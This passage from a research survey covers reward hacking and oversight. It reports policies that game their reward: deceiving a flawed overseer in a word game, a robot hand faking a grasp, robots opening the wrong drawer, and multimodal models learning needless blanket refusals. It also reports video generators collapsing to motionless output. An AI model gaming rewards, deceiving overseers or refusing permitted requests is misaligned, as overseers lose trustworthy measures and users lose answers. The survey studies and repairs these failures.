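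- **Critiques:** a second model names bad words that the program would guess before a target, so the overseer no longer has to search the bad words either.

To put the protocols under pressure, the researchers also rewarded the model for raising the flawed overseer's score above that of a flawless one. Where the two overseers agreed, the reward didn't change. The table gives the true score without this incentive and with it at a strength of 0.75:

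| Overseer's flaw | Overseer alone | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

When the negligent overseer worked alone and the incentive was in place, the true score fell to 1.73 while the overseer still reported 4.00. Critiques completely removed the effect of negligence, but this follows from the design, since the overseer never has to look for bad words itself. No protocol corrected bias, because the overseer still made the final comparison.

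The overseer withstood a stronger incentive with consultancy than without it. In a separate test without consultancy, where the overseer ignored only one bad word, an incentive strength of 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65, while the overseer's score barely moved. With consultancy and an overseer that ignored two bad words, a strength of 0.75 cut the true score by only about 0.3. Because the overseer with consultancy ignored more bad words, the comparison probably understates consultancy's advantage in these runs.

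That advantage may come partly from slower learning. When the overseer was flawless, the model reached a true score of 2.7 after about 50 steps with the overseer alone, 200 with consultancy and 300 with critiques. The researchers gave the two assisted protocols twice as many steps, and each step with critiques took about twice as much computation as one with consultancy. They say longer runs might have produced more hacking. The assisted protocols did reduce the overseer's work, from 9.0 comparisons per clue to 4.5 and 2.3.

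The researchers also replaced the model with a best-of-n search, which sampled eight clues, chose the most rewarding targets for each, and kept the clue with the highest reward. With a negligent overseer and the full incentive, the search's true score was 1.12 with the overseer alone and 1.09 with consultancy, so consultancy gave no protection. Critiques kept the score at 3.07. The researchers suspect that the search exploited noise in the guessing program. Developers should therefore test a protocol with more than one optimiser before concluding that it is robust.

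The game also makes critiques look safer than they may be elsewhere. A commenter pointed out that the strongest possible critique names the same bad word that determines the true score. A critic in this game therefore can't win with a persuasive but false objection, as critics sometimes can in arguments about mathematics.

### Comparing the approaches

Developers can combine these approaches, but the benefit depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai give an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Using the same model as rubric judge, critic and weak supervisor would bring a system closer to perfect correlation.

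| Approach | What it assumes about the overseer | Main cost | Tested under optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Can split the work and catch errors when combining the parts | Many helpers, retrained each round | In 2023, Burns and colleagues described the work as mainly theory and toy problems |
| Process rewards | Can judge each step and notice missing ones | A verdict on every step | Depends on what scores the steps; large-scale training has exploited neural reward models |
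| Rubrics | Can list in advance what makes an answer good or bad | Writing criteria for each prompt, and a strong judge | Yes; policies exploited both the judge and the rubric |
| Weak-to-strong training | Makes mistakes that the student doesn't share or easily copy | Little for labels, but correct answers are needed to measure success | Burns and colleagues tested reward-model accuracy, without training a policy against it |
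| Oversight in stages | Can reliably oversee a slightly stronger model | A trusted model for every stage | Engels and colleagues used prompted players, with no training against the overseer |
| Consultancy and critiques with an incentive to deceive | Can check a single claim without bias | More training steps, plus a second model for critiques | Yes, in a word game; consultancy failed under best-of-n |

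## Rewards from camera images for robots

A simulated robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had trained agents on a reward learned from people's choices between clips of behaviour. The clips lasted one or two seconds, according to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, and a person picked the one that came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The developers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. More labels from the same view would probably not have helped, because a hand in front of an object and a hand around it can look almost identical to a single camera.

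### From frames to a score

A visual reward model takes the place of the person. It receives camera frames and a written instruction, and returns one of three kinds of score:

- **Image–text similarity.** One network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the instruction. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
- **Success classification.** A vision-language model decides whether the robot has completed the task. The reward is its answer, or the probability it gives to "yes".
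- **Progress prediction.** The model estimates how much of the task the robot has done, either once at the end or after every frame.

Similarity can be a very poor measure of whether a robot has succeeded. Luo and colleagues used a similarity model called LIV to reward a simulated robot for stacking a cube. When they trained one policy on the simulator's success signal, successful stacks rose from 20 to 63 out of 64, but average similarity fell from −0.170 to −0.178. Training on similarity raised average similarity to −0.163 but cut successful stacks to 6.

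In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found that policies in simulation learned nearly as well from predicted progress as from the simulator's true reward, but significantly worse from predicted success or failure. A five-point progress scale worked about as well as a continuous one, and people can label progress more consistently with it.

### RoboReward and Robometer

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instructions paired with videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Together with real robot evaluations, this gave 45,072 training examples, each scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

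Without the artificial failures, the average error of the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model was 1.45 points on the full benchmark. It fell to 1.08 with changed instructions and to 0.85 with the shortened videos as well. On test videos from RoboArena, a set of real evaluations on one type of robot, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases, so a test on that robot alone would have missed the improvement.

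The 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The team then used it to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdicts | 75% | 90% |

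Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos is a good guide to the results of training with it. In their simulations, the two had a correlation of 0.83. That comparison included reward models ranging from untrained to fully trained, so it can't rule out that an accurate model would still reward a specific error.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model, on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. It takes eight frames and estimates progress and the probability of success after each one. Given two videos, it also predicts which one better follows the instruction. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored, because training only requires ranking a demonstration above a failure.

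The team added two kinds of artificial example. In one, the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, and the target progress is zero. In the other, part of a demonstration runs backwards, and the target progress falls.

Liang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes outside the training data. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and adding real failures gave 0.64. RoboReward-4B scored 0.50.

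Robometer's rewards also worked better for training a real robot. In about 45 minutes, success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward. With 20 trials each, that gap is a little over two standard errors. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

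### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that Robometer has the same weakness. Their evaluation, CriticHack, trains policies on a visual reward but measures the results using the simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward model does not receive.

In the main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An episode counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opens the upper drawer by more than another 20 mm and doesn't complete the task. A policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The team then trained it further on different rewards, with 5,040 episodes per run:

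| Training reward | Runs | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The success rate rose in every run, so a developer who watched only that would have missed a difference in how the policies failed. Across eight runs with each reward, policies trained on Robometer's success probability had 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than those trained on the completion signal, give or take 3.3. KL divergence would not have revealed the difference either, because the two sets of policies ended about equally far from the initial policy, at 2.5 and 2.3 nats per decision.

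The usual accuracy test also looked reassuring. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's episodes was 0.850. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-drawer failures, and most of the other 352 made little progress and were easy to recognise. The overall figure is a weighted average:

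$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850$$

Robometer was therefore barely better than guessing at distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

To find out what Robometer had missed, the team scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "Pick up the cup", the average scores fell below 0.02. But when the instruction named the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. Robometer recognised the action but not which drawer the instruction named. It may not have learned this distinction from its training examples with mismatched instructions, since a model can usually reject a video of an entirely different task without identifying the object.

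Stronger selection can also reduce success. In another test, the team froze the policy's network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs, which determine the actions the network generates. Training used Robometer's score, so it favoured the inputs that scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

### Predicting the failure before training

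The amplification rule explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures can both become more common. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both far above the overall average of 0.32. Training could therefore replace low-scoring failures with either outcome.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a check to run before training, with the same steps as the earlier checklist. If wrong-object failures score higher than the episodes they can replace, the check predicts that these failures will increase. The check took 120 to 512 episodes, a small fraction of one training run. A simulator can label the episodes, or people can label videos from a real robot.

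On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other episode. In the second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy tends to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy takes the place of stacking the target, and decoy stacks should be compared only with successes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, the team predicted trouble only if the decoy was in that position.

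The table shows all nine studies. In the drawer studies with a warm start, the policy had already trained on learned rewards. The re-rendered reward is the repair described below.

| Study | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the episodes they can replace | Predicted to rise? | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
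| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, warm start, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, red decoy second, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, red decoy first, Robometer | Below 0.73 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, red or blue decoy second, Robometer | Below 0.67 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
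| Stacking, red decoy second, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The prediction held in all nine studies, and the team made seven of the predictions before training. That is good evidence, although the studies used only two tasks and three initial policies between them. The method predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the first row, reweighting the initial episodes predicted a rise of 7.2 points, while the average rise across eight training runs was 10.2.

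The stacking results also show that testing a reward in only one arrangement can easily mislead. When the target was in the position Robometer favoured, training raised success to 88%. When the two cubes were swapped, the robot trained with the same reward learned to stack the wrong one.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

In the repair, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position after each episode, renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show almost no progress.

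With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. A simpler rule, which removed the whole reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

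Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka robot arm with a matching cabinet. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than the completion signal's, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The differences in success between the three trained policies could easily be due to chance.

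These results come from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was run on real hardware. The repair needs access to the simulator's state, so it can't be used in training on a physical robot. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the simulator stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the episode.

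For training physical robots, a classifier fitted to labelled outcomes may be more practical. Luo and colleagues trained one for the drawer task on 384 episodes. The labels came from the simulator, but people could in principle supply them from video. Training the warm-start policy on the classifier's score alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying that score by Robometer's brought no further benefit.

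### When the wording changes the score

Rewording an instruction can also change the reward, even when the video and the task stay the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. In one example, a model gave a video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

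The team counted a contradiction when a recording scored 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. The table uses the hardest paraphrases, which switch between describing an action and describing its result. The last column gives the true progress, out of 5, of the recording that each model chose from 20:

| Model | Recordings with contradictory scores | Average error | Progress of chosen recording |
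|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.7% | 0.97 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.0% | 1.02 | 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 0.97 | 3.98 |
| RoboReward-8B | 11.4% | 0.45 | 3.96 |

Choosing recordings at random would average 3.16, and always choosing the best one would average 4.56. Flash-Lite and Sonnet had the same average error, but Flash-Lite's choices were hardly better than chance. Across 11 models, those with more contradictions chose worse recordings (contradictions had a 0.88 correlation with the shortfall from the best recording). Larger models were not reliably more stable, and neither were models that reasoned before scoring.

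Averaging scores over several paraphrases reduced contradictions but required several queries per video. Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a penalty on variation between paraphrases, which cut its contradiction rate from 20.0% to 5.7%. The penalty may explain only part of this drop, since the starting model apparently had no reward training. RoboReward-4B, built on a Qwen model of the same size but trained without this penalty, had a contradiction rate of 8.6%.

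A reward model's scores can stay stable when an instruction is reworded and still be wrong. RoboReward-8B was among the most stable models here, but a robot trained on its rewards learned to open the wrong drawer. A model that ignored the drawer's name would give the same score however the drawer was described.

### Tuning the instruction with demonstrations

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) search for a prompt wording that makes a vision-language model's reward more accurate. They began with a model that judged whether a robot had completed a task. On a nut-assembly task, the reward rose throughout training but the robot never succeeded, because the model often reported success too early.

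Their method, Demo2Reward, uses 3 to 20 demonstrations with labels showing when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration into clips that end at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model looks at the reward model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new instruction if it improves

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

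On a can-moving task, tuning cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes the model recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The instruction's score under the formula rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that rejected every clip would score 1.000, so the search can easily get stuck on a useless instruction. The team therefore restarted the search several times and kept the best result.

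On four simulated tasks, the tuned instructions led to better policies than the untuned success detector, RoboReward, a progress predictor called GVL, and RoboCLIP, which measures similarity to a demonstration video. Most of these alternatives rarely produced a working policy. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the tuned reward matched a hand-written success check over three runs.

The zero false-positive rate comes from the same demonstrations that the method used to tune the instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction may stop working if the view changes. One tuned instruction described a blue stick as red because of how it looked beside the gripper. The demonstrations also contain only successful attempts and their earlier stages, so rejecting every unfinished clip is no evidence that the reward would reject a robot that opened the wrong drawer.

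### Adopting a visual reward

1. **Include hard negatives.** Record episodes in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object, with both objects in view, and swap their positions. Use some of these to run the check before training. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples to reward models' training data, but they did not retrain Robometer to test the remedy. Changing the instruction on existing videos may not be enough, since RoboReward's training already included many examples of that kind.

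2. **Use several views.** A side camera could have shown the gap between the 2017 hand and its object. As with ensembles, the lowest score across views can expose a false grasp that the average would hide. Extra views won't help with the wrong drawer, which is already visible. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from several viewpoints but have not tested it.

3. **Add other sensors where they measure the outcome directly.** A position sensor on the middle drawer would record how far it opened, whatever the camera showed. The simulator's completion signal was a reward of this kind, and it raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. A sensor that records only the gripper closing would be weaker evidence, because the gripper can close on the wrong object.

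4. **Measure outcomes without the reward's camera.** Use sensors, or people who can inspect the scene, and keep their results out of the reward. Count wrong-object actions even in successful episodes. When Luo and colleagues did this, they found that training on Robometer had raised the share of episodes in which the robot opened the upper drawer by 15.7 points, compared with 10.9 points when they counted only failures.

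## Rewards for models that read or generate images

When a model answers questions about images, the reward often doesn't take the image as input, unlike a robot's visual reward, which receives the camera image. A program compares the final answer with a stored one, so a correct answer gets full marks whether the model used the image or guessed from the question. Image and video generators have a different problem, because the image or video is the output and training can alter any part of it to raise a learned score.

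### Earning the reward without the image

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of chart questions from their wording and general knowledge. It gets the same reward on those questions with or without the chart, so only the other 40% reward it for using the chart.

Developers can test for this by removing the image or swapping it for another. They test the policy by asking the question again and checking whether the answer changes, and the reward by checking whether the original answer's score changes. Swapping is usually better because a missing image is an unusual input, which may itself change the answer. The new image must have a different correct answer, since otherwise even a model that uses the image would give the same answer. A reward that only compares answers with a stored solution will give the original answer the same score whatever the image, so developers who use one should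 remove questions that a model can answer without the image.

A model whose answers change when the image is removed may still be using the wrong part of the image. *PushupBench* (2026) trained a model to count repetitions in exercise videos, and the model learned to read on-screen counters instead of following the movement. Removing the video would have changed its answers, so only a narrower test, such as covering the counters, would have exposed the shortcut. The researchers removed 105 videos with counters or timers, 2.4% of the total, from the training data.

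### A reward that favours refusing

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) tests rewards that don't depend on the image. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. The right choice earned 3 points on a risky example and 1.5 on a harmless one, and the wrong choice lost the same amount.

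The training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless examples, so a model that refused everything would average

$$\frac{234\times 3-415\times 1.5}{649}=0.12$$

A model that answered everything would average −0.12. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart therefore does best by always refusing, and a small penalty for each word pushes it further towards short refusals. Another version of the training set included 260 ambiguous examples, on which refusing earned 2 points and answering only 0.5. The advantage of always refusing is 0.73 points in that version, up from 0.24.

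The team defined the hacking rate as the share of the trained model's responses that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled as hacking. Its instructions listed needless refusals, stock phrases and generic replies that ignore the image or question. The table shows the rates without ambiguous examples:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
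| Also rewards words shared with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also checks keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The smallest model's rate under the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1% with ambiguous examples. Without those examples, even the largest model answered 54.9% of the test questions worse than it had before training.

The keyword check gave credit for mentioning items from a list of, on average, about 19 things visible in the image. It also penalised words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer. A model could earn credit by naming a knife and a table in a stock refusal, without using either to judge the request. The resulting increases of 2 to 3 points are within sampling error for 320 test questions, but scores rose at all four sizes.

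On chart questions, the team instead had the 235-billion-parameter model check whether the image supported the response's claims. Adding this semantic judge lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The team concludes that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison supports it only weakly, because the two checks ran on different tasks and the training judge was the same model that the team used to detect hacking. The policy may partly have learned to pass that model's checks.

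A separate stress test compared three training algorithms at 2 to 8 billion parameters. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for most other responses:

| Algorithm | How it treats rewards or updates | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Compares each response with its group's average and scales by the group's spread | 48–53% |
| RLOO | Compares each response with the average of the others | 67–68% |
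| DAPO | Limits increases and decreases in probability separately | 67.2% at 2B, 45.5% at 8B |

The team suggests that GRPO's scaling dilutes extreme rewards and so slows the exploit. None of the three algorithms made the reward safe, and their ranking might change if each were tuned separately, because they shared most settings.

### When a model stops following the video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) measured how quickly such a shortcut forms. Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on video questions, then tested checkpoints on 640 new five-option questions about the order of events. Xu shuffled the videos' frames and recorded how often the model's answers stayed the same.

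With a reward for correct answers and a little credit for format, that share stayed at 75–78% until about step 16. It then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps in each of two runs. A developer who checked only every hundred steps would have missed the transition.

Xu then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer was correct and shuffling didn't change it. With λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to 89% and then fell to 67%, so the shift towards the shortcut did reverse. With λ = 2, the share settled at about 48%.

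The penalty also worked better when it was introduced early. Xu took checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The share fell to 60% when this training started before the rise, but ended between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. More steps might have brought the later checkpoints down to the same level.

These figures make the penalty look more successful than it was. Combining them with the accuracy Xu reports gives the share of questions in each category:

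| Penalty λ | Correct, unchanged by shuffling | Correct, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, correct answers that depended on frame order rose by 13 points, but wrong answers that did so rose by 30. Total accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as mostly guesswork that the penalty removed.

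The reward formula may also explain the result. A correct answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled earns 1 − λ, which is zero at λ = 1, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. So at λ = 1, if a single frame is enough to answer a question, the model earns more for a wrong answer than for a correct one. Keeping λ below 0.9 would avoid this, but Xu tested no value between 0 and 1. The experiment also covers only one model, and shuffling tests whether the model uses the order of events, not whether it uses the frames at all.

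### Reward models that judge only the text

A learned reward can score responses without using the image it receives. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets of human or AI preferences between responses to an image and a question. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points.

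On pairs from the other two datasets, accuracy averaged 68.1% even with the images, because the text shortcuts no longer worked. One dataset, for example, made its bad responses by inserting false details into good ones, so a reward model could learn to reject irrelevant description without checking the picture. Balancing the lengths of good and bad responses barely reduced a text-only model's performance, so length was not the main clue.

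The remedy trains a second reward model without images alongside the main one. If L is the main model's loss on a pair and L_text is the text-only model's, the pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L+L_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the main model gives the correct verdict a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.22. If the text-only model gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the text is misleading. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no more computation than before.

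Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original dataset fell by about one point. Reweighting also helped when Li, Wen and colleagues used reward models trained on one dataset to choose among 64 responses. On a visual question benchmark, selection with the ordinary model scored 39.9, below the 43.4 that the policy achieved without selection, while selection with the reweighted model scored 44.5. However, reweighting may also give mislabelled pairs more weight, because the text-only model gets those wrong too.

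### How image and video generators exploit a preference score

Most current image and video generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Some training methods calculate how small changes in the output would change the reward, then adjust the generator to raise it. They optimise the reward more directly than methods that rely on sampling, which can reinforce a high-scoring flaw only after one turns up by chance.

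Oversaturated colours are a typical result of training an image generator against a reward model. If labellers prefer slightly more vivid pictures, the reward model may learn that more colour is better without learning at what point more colour makes a picture worse. Training can then push the colour beyond anything the labellers saw.

A generator's pictures become less varied when one style scores a little higher than the rest. If 10% of the pictures have that style and it scores 0.2 points more, the exponential tilt with β = 0.05 raises its share to 86%. Each picture may still look good, so a reward that scores pictures one at a time can't detect the loss of variety.

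Rewarding consistency between video frames can produce motionless video, since identical frames are perfectly consistent. Wang and colleagues also list blank images, blurred frames and three-dimensional objects with several front faces. The extra faces exploit rewards that judge flat images.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, tracked the decline in a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it against a fixed reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video, which saves the cost of producing every frame:

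| Training step | Reward | Motion score | Image quality | Subject consistency | Spread of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.74 |

The last column compares how varied the generated and real videos are in the reward model's representations. Motion more than halved while image quality fell by only 4 points, so a developer who watched only image quality would have thought the damage was mild. This run also included a training term that kept the generator close to real videos. Without that term, the videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

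### Two repairs for video rewards

Su and colleagues keep the reward up to date by retraining its scoring layers ten times for every update of the generator. Each time, the reward model learns to score preferred real videos above both the generator's latest outputs and poor real videos, such as static ones. Without the poor real videos, it could learn only to tell real videos from generated ones.

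With frequent retraining alone, the motion score in two runs rose above 80 and then fell below 20. The full method also stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as a real one for the same prompt, and keeps the two videos similar in the reward model's internal features. After 600 steps, the motion score was 86.7, but image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4.

The gain on the VBench video benchmark was small, from 83.96 to 84.92. The paper gives two different motion scores for the fixed reward at step 500, 54.2 and 67.1, so the exact figures need confirmation. The general pattern matches the earlier experiment on language models, where fresh data helped but the reward still needed other limits.

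Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, repaired the reward model itself. They made three altered versions of each edited video, one with frames held for two steps, one with frames held for four, and one frozen. A standard combination of appearance and consistency scores ranked a slowed or frozen version highest in 97% of cases. But people preferred the unslowed edit to the version with frames held for two steps in 96% of votes.

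Three of the four candidates lacked motion, so choosing at random would pick one of them 75% of the time. Two learned video rewards picked one in 76% and 80% of cases, which suggests that overall they barely distinguished the candidate with motion from those without. The combined score was clearly biased against motion.

Fine-tuning one generator on the combined score cut motion by 61%, even though the videos matched their prompts slightly better. Fine-tuning a second generator on the same score increased motion by 19%, so the effect depends on the generator too. Best-of-n selection caused no comparable loss of motion, because few of the clips it chose from were frozen. A developer who tested the reward only by selection would therefore have missed the problem.

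The repaired reward model also receives the differences between successive frames. It learned from pairs that ranked original videos above slowed ones, and also above videos with random jitter added to each frame so that it wouldn't simply reward movement. A further training term kept its scores close to an earlier model's quality scores. The correlation with human quality ratings was 0.40 without that term and 0.57 in the final version.

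The new reward scored the original video higher in every benchmark case, and fine-tuning on it increased motion by only 1% and 9% in the two generators. The reward was less reliable when the false motion came from another video, matching people's judgments on 77% of those pairs. A generator trained for longer might therefore learn to add the wrong movement.

### Larger reward models

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested whether larger reward models resist exploitation. The ByteDance team trained vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare a generated image with a reference image for the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the generated image is better. People then checked how well the trained generators' pictures matched their prompts:

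| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on other datasets | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Larger reward models clearly improved the match, especially for Seedream. Accuracy on other datasets followed the results more closely than accuracy on familiar data did, which agrees with the finding on text shortcuts.

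Wu and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking. Their evidence is that rewards kept varying late in training with the 26-billion-parameter model but settled into a narrow range with the smaller ones. They take low variation as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto a few high-scoring outputs. But rewards can vary because some prompts are harder than others, even if every picture has the same style. Low variation can also mean that most pictures are good. Measuring diversity directly and having people compare checkpoints would test the claim better.

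### Tying the reward to what is in the picture

Developers can require a model that answers questions about images to state its visual evidence, then check that evidence against the image. This can expose an invented observation behind a correct answer, much as process rewards can expose an invented reasoning step. A keyword check would reward responses that merely list objects, so the verifier has to judge whether the evidence supports the answer.

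A vision-language judge makes different errors, because it may respond to how convincing something looks. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes using one to reward a video generator for solving mazes. The generator learned to show an agent moving smoothly and confidently along a wrong path, and the judge gave these videos high scores. Training was stable when the reward came from a rule that compared the path with the correct one and gave partial credit. Such a rule needs a known solution and doesn't measure other qualities of the video.

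For open-ended pictures, a separate detector can check whether the image matches parts of the prompt. If the prompt asks for three apples to the left of a cup, an object detector can count the apples and locate the cup. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to an object, can also measure size and overlap. Both tools make errors of their own, which a generator might learn to exploit. It might draw patches that the detector counts as apples, or space objects unnaturally so that the segmentation model can separate them.

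*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an object detector as one reward alongside learned scores for appearance and prompt match. According to the summary in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, the generator could exploit the appearance and consistency rewards when each was used alone, and combining rewards only partly solved the problem. In the video-editing work, Li, Gao and colleagues added a measure of how pixels move between frames to the reward, but the two generators still lost 35% and 88% of their motion. Developers should therefore keep at least one detector out of the reward as an independent check.

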